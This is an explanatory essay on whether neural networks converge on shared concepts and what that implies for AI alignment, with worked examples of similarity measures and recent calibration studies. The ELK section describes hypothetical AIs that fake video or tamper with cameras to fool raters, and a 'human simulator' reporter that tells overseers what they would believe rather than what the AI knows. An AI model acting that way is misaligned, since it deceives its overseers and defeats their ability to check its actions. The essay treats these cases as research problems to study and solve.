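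An optimist can reply that more varied data would reduce this problem. A network trained on holiday photographs may differ from one trained on satellite images, but a network trained on both, and on medical scans and protein structures, needs representations that work for all of them. Sceptics answer that more data would only extend the human view of the world, because people also designed the instruments that collect the data, using human theories, and decided where to point them. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that their theory predicted but nobody had observed.

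This answer is more convincing for text than for measurements. Physicists can use a theory to decide where to look for a particle, but the theory can't make the particle appear, and they might have found nothing in the collider. Instruments also detect things their users weren't looking for. Two radio astronomers discovered the faint radiation left over from the early universe because it produced noise in their antenna that they couldn't get rid of. Varied instruments therefore strengthen the case that the world causes the agreement, though every dataset still leaves out whatever nobody thought to measure.

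For alignment, the human origin of the data is partly good news. Training a network on human records pushes it toward human concepts, even if the structure of the world alone would not. But developers could change how they train AI. An AI that learned mainly from its own experiments, with instruments it had designed, would be under less pressure to form concepts like ours.

### Whether physics adds up to one ontology

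Even a learner with data from every scale might not end up with a single coherent ontology. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and these do not always turn smoothly into one another. Ray optics, for example, treats light as travelling along lines. When the curved inside of a cup focuses light into a bright curve on the coffee, ray optics predicts that the curve is infinitely bright. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness and a pattern of fine fringes. The fringes get finer as the wavelength gets shorter, but the brightness stays finite unless the wavelength is exactly zero. Physicists use ideas from both theories to understand the pattern. A very capable learner might likewise have a patchwork of ontologies, each suited to some scales.

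A similar worry applies to the physics of gases, a favourite example of natural abstraction. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given large-scale description. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists have to divide the possibilities into cells before they can count them, and classical mechanics does not fix the size of the cells. For a fixed number of particles, cell size doesn't affect differences in entropy, because smaller cells multiply every count by the same factor. The choice of large-scale description matters more. When two gases at the same temperature and pressure mix, an observer calculates a rise in entropy only if they can tell the gases apart.

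These examples count more against the platonic representation hypothesis, which posits a single shared model, than against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which only requires learners to share summaries of particular parts of the world. Two learners could arrive at the same patchwork. They might also use the same summary for very different things, as physicists do when they assign a temperature to both a gas and radiation. The patchwork could still cause trouble for alignment if an AI did most of its planning at scales where people have few concepts.

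### Convergence without Plato

Some philosophical critics accept that networks converge but reject the Platonic interpretation. *Reality and Practice* (2026) points out that the mathematics of Huh and colleagues is purely relational. It compares networks by how they relate inputs to one another, and its idealised learners converge on a kernel that records how often things occur together. Nothing in the derivation requires an ideal reality behind the data.

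*Reality and Practice* proposes an alternative based on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He observed that board games, card games and ball games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblance. The paper treats categories as useful compressions whose members are linked by such similarities. On this view, vision and language correspond because human practice, within physical limits, connects them. Since practices change, the structure on which networks converge reflects the practices of a particular time.

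In the earlier derivation, a dog and then a lead made up 4% of real pairs, against 0.5% by chance, which gave a PMI of 3. In a town where dogs mostly roam free, the figure might be only 1%. The ratio would then be 2 and the PMI 1, and picture and sentence networks trained there would converge on 1 just as closely. Both values describe reality accurately, but they differ because of a local custom. Aliens who had never seen people walk their dogs would have no reason to arrive at either value.

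In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate. They defend the claim that networks share a structure, and reject the claim that this structure represents the fundamental structure of reality. They take no position on whether the shared structure is growing, whether it represents the world accurately, or whether its accuracy is increasing.

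One of Ramidi and Scharp's counterexamples is the dragon. The English word has much the same neighbours as its Portuguese counterpart, including the words for serpent and monster, and pictures of dragons fit the same pattern. Dragons don't exist, so this agreement cannot come from observing them. They suggest that it comes from patterns in human experience of the world, which reappear in the texts and images people make. Part of the agreement may also come from the methods, since many rescale vectors in similar ways and have similar training goals. Ramidi and Scharp compare this to ZIP archives, which share a format whatever kinds of file they contain. They still think a robust shared structure remains after allowing for such effects.

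They also argue that familiar concepts need not be fundamental, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. "Grue" looks like an artificial combination of green and blue. But someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen", and green would then look artificial. Our own concepts might be equally awkward combinations when expressed in the most basic terms of physics.

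This is a good argument against inferring what is fundamental in reality from the concepts networks learn, but alignment doesn't need fundamental concepts. Health is probably not fundamental, and a hospital AI that shared our concept of it would be no less useful as a result. If networks share our concepts because they learn from human experience, though, we have less reason to expect the same concepts in an AI that learns from something else.

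### When similar representations differ in meaning

Even if two networks arrange every input identically, Fodor's puzzle about a state that responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light remains. One influential answer, which Landau and Keren trace to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If animals evolved the state because it helped them respond to dogs, its response to a horse is an error.

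Neural networks have no evolutionary history of this kind, so Landau and Keren turn to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who also allows functions to come from learning or design. Shea considers a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a human. On Shea's account, the copy's internal states would have no settled meaning at first, but could acquire it as the copy learned from success and failure. A network's states could similarly acquire meaning through training, depending on how the rest of the network uses them.

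Landau and Keren also cite a reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues as a sign that some of the measured convergence is spurious. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the result more precisely. After a correction for chance, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared from several measures but remained in those that compare nearest neighbours. The problem of meaning would remain even if every measure had still shown the rise.

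Suppose two neural networks in a hospital each have an internal state that switches on for exactly the same patients, those whose readings are all normal. One network uses it to decide who can go home, and the other uses it to decide whose monitor should call a nurse. The state is on for a patient under permanent deep sedation. This is a serious error in the first network, because the patient is not fit to leave, but it may be correct in the second, because no reading needs attention. A comparison of the two networks' representations would find a perfect match.

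## The case for methods that work whatever concepts an AI has

Asking an AI what it knows can fail in much the same way as comparing the two hospital networks. Christiano and colleagues imagine one AI that reports what it knows and another that reports what its questioners would believe. The two AIs can give identical answers to every question whose answer people can check. The researchers build their case for the worst-case standard around this problem.

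### The diamond in the vault

Someone keeps a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's main component is a predictor, a network that takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate some of the predicted videos, and a second network learns to imitate their ratings. The AI searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video gets a high rating from the second network.

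People can't follow most of these plans, so they have to judge them by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera can score as well as one that stops the thief. But the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the diamond is gone, or it could not have worked out why the camera would still show one. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

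The owner could install more cameras or send people to look. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable AI might fool the new cameras too, or incapacitate the visitors and write their report itself. It would also be odd for the owner to buy sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. If the extra sensors did work, that would be "at best an empirical contingency", which nobody could count on beforehand.

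Even rare failures matter when an AI searches through many plans. If one plan in a million fools every sensor, a search through a billion plans will turn up about a thousand that do.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues prefer to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Trainers can teach it with simple cases in which they are sure what happened. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers honestly in these cases will also do so in complicated ones.

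To see what else training might produce, they assume that the predictor and the owner both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for a fact about the world and the arrows show which facts depend on which. The predictor might have a node for every position in space, recording what is there, while the owner has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

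One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's positions and reports which of the owner's descriptions fits. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
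| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes |

The training questions cover only the first two rows, so both reporters get a perfect score. If the people who supplied the answers made any mistakes, training would favour the simulator, because it copies them. In the hospital example, a human simulator would call a patient well whenever a doctor reading the chart would think so, even if the AI's own model contained information showing that the chart was wrong.

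### Why better training data may not be enough

Trainers could look for cases where the reporters disagree and someone knows the right answer. A trusted person might operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then reveal what happened. A reporter that gave the fooled observers' answer would lose points. But the operator can only use tricks that depend on things people understand. Training could produce a better simulator that works out what a person would conclude after checking for every trick a person could think of. This simulator would pass the new test but still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

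AI assistants could teach people more science, so that operators could invent subtler tricks, but Christiano and colleagues respond that learning to predict something may take much less computation than learning to explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a solution that takes little more computation than training the predictor alone, and within that limit human understanding might fall behind the AI's.

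A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have people adopt it. But the best model might contain nothing that obviously corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Its users could predict the video very well and still not know whether the diamond was safe. They would first have to find out which parts of the model amount to a diamond, a problem called ontology identification. ARC calls this mapping between an AI's model and a person's the core difficulty of its report. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people might recognise the right mapping once they saw it, but want to be able to explain how they would do so.

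### How a preference for simplicity stops helping

If the data can't distinguish the two reporters, trainers could penalise complexity so that training selects the one with the shorter description. This seems to favour the translator, which needs only a dictionary of how each human concept appears in the predictor's model. The simulator needs a description of the whole human model, including how the concepts relate to one another and how people draw conclusions from what they see.

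The penalty selects the translator only while the translator's dictionary is shorter than the simulator's description. The simulator needs only the video and the actions from the predictor, so its description stays the same length however large the predictor becomes, but the dictionary can keep growing with the predictor.

Suppose the reporter has to state how many people are in a room, and *H* is 1,000 pages. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, the dictionary has to define which arrangements of bodies are people, which might take 200 pages. If the predictor represents it as molecules, the dictionary must also define which arrangements of molecules are bodies, and it grows to 500 pages. It reaches 800 pages with atoms and 1,100 with the fields that physicists use to describe atoms. That last dictionary is longer than *H*, so the penalty selects the simulator. The page counts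 are invented, but the layers come from Christiano and colleagues.

Training a separate reporter for each question would delay the switch, because each dictionary would cover only a few concepts while each simulator would still need the whole human model. It would not prevent the switch, because even a single dictionary entry has no obvious maximum length. Christiano and colleagues grant that the physical example is unrealistic and that the world has only finite complexity. Their argument still holds if any mismatch makes *D* longer than *H*. The theorem about natural latents doesn't rule out such a mismatch, because it doesn't limit how long a translation can be.

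A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer any question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion nodes, the translator may have to consult many of them, and the human reasoning behind the training questions may be fairly quick. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a well-chosen set of training questions would give the translator the advantage. They also tried several other penalties, found a way each could fail, and ended up unsure whether ELK has a fundamental difficulty or just many technical ones. Their counterexamples show that particular methods can fail, but they don't show that every method must.

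### The mismatches they expected

Christiano and colleagues thought that a mismatch between layers of physics was unlikely and might also be unusually manageable. Scientists could track how the new structures make up the old ones, and training with a suitable penalty would have a relatively good chance of finding the translation.

Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy models, which would offer no such help. A model like this might mix its beliefs about the world with rules for its own thinking, or predict well from a tangle of correlations with no higher or lower levels. They found these models hard to describe, and suspected that people who expect AI to use familiar concepts lack imagination. But they also thought these people might be right, and said they didn't know enough to be confident. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of what remained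 of the ELK problem.

Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that language models mostly use human concepts but that some of their computation is quite alien. Researchers could then find many familiar features in every network they examined, yet a plan could still depend on the part they could not interpret.

### Worst cases as a research method

Christiano and colleagues plan for problems that may never arise, partly because such problems might come with little warning. A method that works only while people can outsmart AI systems may fail soon after the systems overtake us, and developers may not have time to find another.

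The stricter standard can also speed up research. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes alternating between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. Thinking of such a story is often easier than finding out how the algorithm behaves in practice. The story can be as simple as the vault example, since a method that is supposed to work in every case has to work in simple ones. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though nobody eavesdrops on most messages, because a code that is secure under this assumption is also secure under milder ones.

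This case does not require a pessimistic forecast. In the discussion below *My research methodology*, a critic argued that training produces strategically deceptive AI by default. Christiano replied that he was more optimistic, mainly because he thought it much more likely that "winging it" would work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter. He wanted theory and experiments to proceed at the same time.

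Many people object that real networks won't learn anything as tidy as a Bayes net or a simulation of physics. Christiano agrees that they will be messier, but expects their thinking to include steps that resemble these. He knows of no alignment method that works because a network is messy, so he doubts that a method that fails on a tidy model would succeed on a complicated one. This is a good answer to people who think messiness will solve the problem, but it has less force against Wentworth, who expects real networks to be orderly, with concepts close to ours. If Wentworth is right, *D* may be short in practice, and the direct translator may be the reporter that training finds. But a method that relied on this would need another empirical assumption to hold.

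### Yudkowsky on reflective concepts

Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects the alien concepts that Christiano and colleagues prepare for. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* lists the reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2022 for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster. In one entry, which Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He predicts that little inside the language model GPT-3 would translate into comprehensible human thinking, even if researchers could read it. He says people might solve every problem on the list with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but they have to get the first critical attempt right.

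Yudkowsky may once have been more hopeful about ontology identification. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* who used to work at MIRI remembers thinking that the problem was hard and critical. Yudkowsky, as the commenter recalls, seemed to think that developers would probably solve it while making AI more capable, because the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond is stable.

In a June 2024 comment on the same essay, Yudkowsky said he expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internals. For example, whether a proof is easy to understand depends on the reader, unlike whether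 something is an electron. An AI might have no notion of effort and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them.

The boundary between the two kinds of concept is not always obvious. One participant in the discussion suggested "marriage" as a concept that isn't reflective. Another replied that after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest may say two people were never married, while someone else says they were. The priest and the other person agree about what happened but give different weight to religion and law.

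Yudkowsky considers corrigibility and human values heavily reflective, meaning that they refer to the agent that has them. People want to be happy, free of pain and in some control of their own future. By contrast, a robot that only wanted to minimize the amount of blue in the universe would need to consider itself only if it were blue. If Yudkowsky is right, agreement between networks about edges, objects or electrons is weak evidence that they share the concepts alignment needs most.

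### Whether predicting people requires their concepts

Another participant in the discussion replied that people are part of the world an AI has to predict. Our values depend on how we work internally, but so does our behaviour, and treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. The hospital AI would struggle to predict which patients will refuse an operation without representing what they care about. An efficient model of people should therefore contain something like their values, even if the AI doesn't share them.

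A sceptic objected that what people say they value differs from what they pursue. The defender answered that an AI would need to represent both, since people use their stated values to think about themselves, which affects what they do. The defender also thought, with less confidence, that the AI would represent what people would come to value after more reflection, and compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, where it helps to know the right answer.

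Wentworth illustrated the opposite possibility, which he did not expect, with an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could do well in an exam by simulating which answers the examiner would give marks for, without using the examiner's concepts. This resembles the human simulator, and it works as long as there is an examiner to predict. But the AI's owners might then ask it to run a company in a way they would accept, with nobody available to judge the results. It would have to rely on its own stand-in for "accept", which training tested only while people were present.

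No computer could run that simulation, and an AI with limited resources has good reason to use concepts like goals and beliefs as shortcuts. The example shows that accurate prediction doesn't strictly require our concepts, not that a real AI would do without them. A commenter in a later copy of the discussion gave a more realistic reason to doubt that an AI would rely on our concepts. Human concepts predict the world with some error, and an AI may need different ones to predict it much more accurately. It could still understand our concepts, but as a flawed model that other creatures use.

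Another commenter argued that an AI with completely alien concepts could not learn from our books. It would have to rediscover science through its own experiments, which might take decades, and people could switch it off in the meantime. This is a reasonable argument against an AI's concepts being completely alien. But it does not apply to the view in Yudkowsky's 2024 comment that an AI could share our concept of an electron, and so learn our physics, but still lack our concept of a good life.

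Wentworth answered Yudkowsky's comment a year and a half later, accepting, though not confidently, that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that models people. But an AI would use the concept to predict us, not in its own thinking as we do. The same could be true of many other reflective concepts.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful that an AI that has a concept will also be motivated by it. Current AI systems learn what honesty and helpfulness mean very early in their development, which makes these concepts likelier to shape their motives. Natural selection could not make genetic fitness our goal in this way, because our ancestors had no concept of it. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a critique of the AI company Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, also counts language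 models' grasp of human values as good news. But it doubts that their concepts match ours precisely enough to withstand strong optimisation. Even a direct translator would have this weakness if its translations were slightly wrong.

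## Whether whole networks arrange the same inputs alike

Whether alien concepts are a serious possibility depends partly on how alike real networks are. The broadest test compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. It doesn't require knowing what any single feature means, so researchers can run it on hundreds of pairs of networks. They still disagree about the results, largely because two networks can look almost identical by one measure and quite different by another.

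### Three measures on five photographs

Suppose two vision networks each turn a photograph into a single number. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with one we can picture the photographs as points on a line.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Van | 6 | 12 |
| Lorry | 8 | 10 |
| Teapot | 20 | 7 |

Both networks put the spaniel beside the wolf and the van beside the lorry, but A puts the teapot far beyond the vehicles, while B puts it between the vehicles and the animals.

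Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the order of the distances. Five photographs make ten pairs. For each network, we rank the ten distances from smallest to largest, and then compare the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks, *m* is the number of pairs and no distances are tied, the score is

RSA = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)).

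RSA is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The distance from spaniel to van is the fourth smallest of the ten in A but the largest in B, so this pair adds (10 − 4)² = 36 to the sum of squared rank differences. That sum is 144, which gives an RSA of 0.13.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two kernels, the tables of inner products between inputs. We first subtract each network's average, which leaves −7, −6, −1, 1 and 13 for A, and −6, −5, 6, 4 and 1 for B. If *K* and *L* are the kernels of these centred numbers, then

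CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all *i* and *j*. With one number per photograph, this is just the square of the ordinary correlation between the two columns. Here it comes to 83² / (256 × 114), or 0.24.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only each input's *k* closest neighbours. If *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of input *i* and there are *n* inputs, then

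score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

With *k* = 1 the two networks score 1, because every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both. With *k* = 2 they score 0.6, because some second neighbours differ. The spaniel's, for example, is the van in A and the teapot in B. Two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.25 for one neighbour and 0.5 for two, so 0.6 is barely better than chance.

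The same two networks therefore score 0.13, 0.24, 0.6 or 1, depending on the measure. In the forms used here, none of the three measures changes if a network shifts, rotates, mirrors or uniformly enlarges its whole arrangement. RSA also stays the same under any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order. Such stretching can change CKA, but large contrasts dominate that score. The teapot alone supplies 169 of the 256 in A's sum of squares, and a network could shuffle its breeds of dog with little effect on the score. The nearest-neighbour score does not depend on the distances, the order of the neighbours within the chosen *k*, or anything outside that group. With *k* = 1, it does not reflect the disagreement about the teapot.

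### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues mainly used the nearest-neighbour score, with *k* = 10. They compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and counted how many of 19 other image tasks each model could solve. Models that solved many tasks arranged the photographs similarly, while weaker models varied more.

However, 60 of the 78 models came from one family of architectures and learned by contrastive training, many of them on artificial images. A network that has seen only artificial images may be both bad at ordinary tasks and unusual in how it arranges photographs. Training data, not just capability, could therefore explain part of the pattern.

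The more surprising test compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and checked whether a picture and its caption had the same neighbours. They didn't know which layers to compare, so they tried every layer of one model against every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher, and the relationship was roughly linear. Vision models trained on captioned images matched best, though they matched less well after further training to sort images into categories.

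The top score of 0.16 means a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the effect is clear, though most neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether those differences are noise or real disagreement.

They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict because it counts every pair of inputs, and exactly how far a network places an orange from Bill Gates may not matter. Smaller neighbourhoods gave a clearer trend. Their argument is a sensible reason to prefer neighbours, but the best-known evidence for convergence depends on a measure they adopted after another had shown little, so later researchers had good reason to check it.

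### Agreement that arises by chance

Even networks that have nothing in common can get a high similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons, both of which have more effect in larger networks.

One is width, the number of values in each representation. Two long lists of random numbers are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so in a very wide network that produced only noise, every input would resemble itself and nothing else. Two such networks would have almost the same kernel, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA would approach 1. Width also inflates real but partial similarity. Gröger and colleagues show that a true CKA of 0.25 would drift towards 1 as the networks got wider, if the number of inputs stayed the same. Some of the language models in the Wikipedia test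 had eight times as many values per caption as there were captions. Width affects the nearest-neighbour score much less, because that score's chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while a 40-layer network and an 80-layer one have 3,200. Keeping only the highest score therefore tends to give deeper networks a higher result, even if all the scores are random. This affects every measure, including the nearest-neighbour score.

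Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They assign the captions to the pictures at random, using the same assignment for every layer, then recompute all the layer comparisons and keep the highest score. They repeat this at least 200 times to find out what the procedure produces when there is no relationship to detect. The threshold τ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If *s* is the real score, the calibrated score is

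max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation onto the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

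A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point to the step that keeps the highest score over all layers. The layers that score highest on shuffled captions need not be the ones that produced the real score. Suppose the best real score is 0.40, from a pair of layers that would reach only 0.10 by chance, but another pair would reach 0.35 by chance. The calibrated score is 0.33 when judged against its own layers' chance level, but only 0.08 when judged against the highest chance level anywhere in the networks. Larger models can lose more this way, because the chance level grows with the number of directions their representations actually use.

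In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the trend between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models. When they instead compared layers at a fixed position, either halfway through the language model or at its end, calibration did not reverse the trend. The loss of the CKA trend is therefore weaker evidence against convergence than it first appeared, and whether overall layouts converge is unsettled.

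Uncalibrated CKA is still hard to interpret, even between networks that process the same kind of data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, while untrained models with random weights had 0.864. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from their architecture and the inputs.

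Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Language models may therefore encode a question in similar ways but work out the answer differently. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but these are raw scores, and the chance level could differ between early and late layers.

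### Neighbours in a larger collection

The agreement measured by the nearest-neighbour score remained after calibration, but an input's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, a photograph of a sports car may have no close match, so its nearest neighbours in both a vision model and a language model are other vehicles. In a much larger collection, the two models may produce different but reasonable matches. The vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

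Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the gallery, the collection from which the neighbours come. The ten-neighbour score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with the original 1,024 pictures and captions to 0.008 with a gallery of 15 million. The score based on only the nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

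A score of 0.008 means about one shared neighbour for every twelve inputs. That is still about 12,000 times chance, which is 10 divided by 15 million. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times, which would be right for a gallery of one million. Either way, they argue that beating chance is not enough, because identical representations would agree however large the gallery was. Most of the matches they show from the large galleries are near-duplicate pictures that their filter missed.

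The measure itself causes part of the fall. Shi and colleagues show that an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger gallery, so the test becomes more demanding as the gallery grows. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same harder test. This is the strongest part of the case, because it shows that a large gallery doesn't force the score towards zero. Koepke and colleagues also tried other models, chose the best layers again for each gallery size, and had an AI system rewrite a million captions at about 500 words each. The longer captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

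The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the gallery. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already about 1%, but in a gallery of 15 million, 1% is 150,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original test detected coarse similarity, such as grouping cars with cars. In a gallery of one million, better language models still matched DINOv2 more closely on the coarse measure, which used 1% of the gallery, but no longer did so on ten neighbours.

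A test of coarse agreement could miss the errors that worry alignment researchers. A hospital AI and a doctor might both group a permanently sedated patient with the other patients in intensive care. Within that group, the AI might treat the patients with the steadiest readings as most like her, while the doctor might choose those least likely to wake up. A test that used large neighbourhoods would still show agreement.

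### Several captions for one picture

The Wikipedia test pairs each picture with one caption, but a picture can have many accurate captions, and a caption can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated pictures for each text and 11 generated captions for each picture. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

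This fall has a different explanation from the fall in the larger gallery. When one text has 12 pictures, each picture's closest neighbours are mostly the other 11, while the text's closest neighbours are texts about something else. The score counts this as disagreement even if both models arrange their inputs sensibly. CKA and RSA hardly changed on the same data, and Koepke and colleagues accept that the fall is a limitation of the nearest-neighbour score. This is a reason to distrust the score on such data, and the fall isn't evidence that the models differ.

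### Whether newer language models agree more

If capability drives convergence, newer language models should match vision models better than those in the original study did. Koepke and colleagues used 19 of the older models to fit a line that predicts a model's nearest-neighbour score from its result on a benchmark, then tested the line on 36 newer models. They measured its accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the newer models' average score, and negative for worse predictions.

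The line worked moderately well for two benchmarks close to what language models do in training, with an *R*² of 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text and 0.30 for choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. On four benchmarks of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, *R*² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. The newer models did better on these benchmarks without matching DINOv2 any more closely. The line failed on all six benchmarks when calibrated RSA or CKA replaced the nearest-neighbour score.

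These results count against a simple rule that more capable models always agree more, but they don't show that convergence has stopped. For three of the four reasoning benchmarks, the line already explained less than half of the variation among the older models. A language model can also get better at arithmetic without learning anything about what objects look like. The vision model in the comparison was always some version of DINOv2, which may limit how high the score can go. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

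### Coarse and fine agreement

Koepke and colleagues tested what vision and language models do share using ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. An AI system described the photographs at various lengths. They used the agreement between pairs of good vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% with RSA. Longer descriptions raised agreement up to about 100–250 words and then made little difference, so a lack of detail in the descriptions can't explain the whole gap.

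The two measures differ because CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which inputs vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Adding all the other directions reduced it to 0.55. It hardly reduced the agreement between pairs of vision models, which suggests that the weaker directions are not just noise. Vision models and language models each seem to organise the finer detail in a consistent way that the other kind does not share.

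Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the detail within them differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. When they compared only photographs of the same class, RSA reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling. When they compared only the average positions of whole classes, RSA was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 that the least similar pair of vision models reached. Agreement within a class was therefore about as good as agreement between classes, relative to the agreement among vision models. The detailed descriptions may have helped, since an AI system that could see the photographs wrote them.

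Averages can also hide large differences between individual inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how much vision models agree about a single image. Selecting images by this measure can raise or lower the agreement between vision models and language models. A similarity score therefore depends partly on which inputs researchers choose.

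### Relations and distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis rests on a comparison between two scores that differ in two ways. The nearest-neighbour score is local and records only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on how strongly they are related. Either difference could explain why calibration affected only one of the scores. The experiments in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separate the effects of these two differences.

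They needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the five-photograph example, network A's tree links spaniel to wolf, van to lorry, wolf to van and lorry to teapot. Network B's tree is the same except that it links wolf to teapot instead of wolf to van. The trees share three of their four links, so the overlap is 0.75.

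Over the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap remained above chance after calibration and generally rose with capability, much as the nearest-neighbour score did. The next step was to make distances count. If a shared link has length *a* in one model and *b* in the other, after adjusting for overall scale, it receives the weight

*w* = exp(−|log(*a*/*b*)| / τ),

where τ now sets how much mismatch is acceptable. A link that is 10% longer in one model has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the nearest-neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value on average. Tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 6%.

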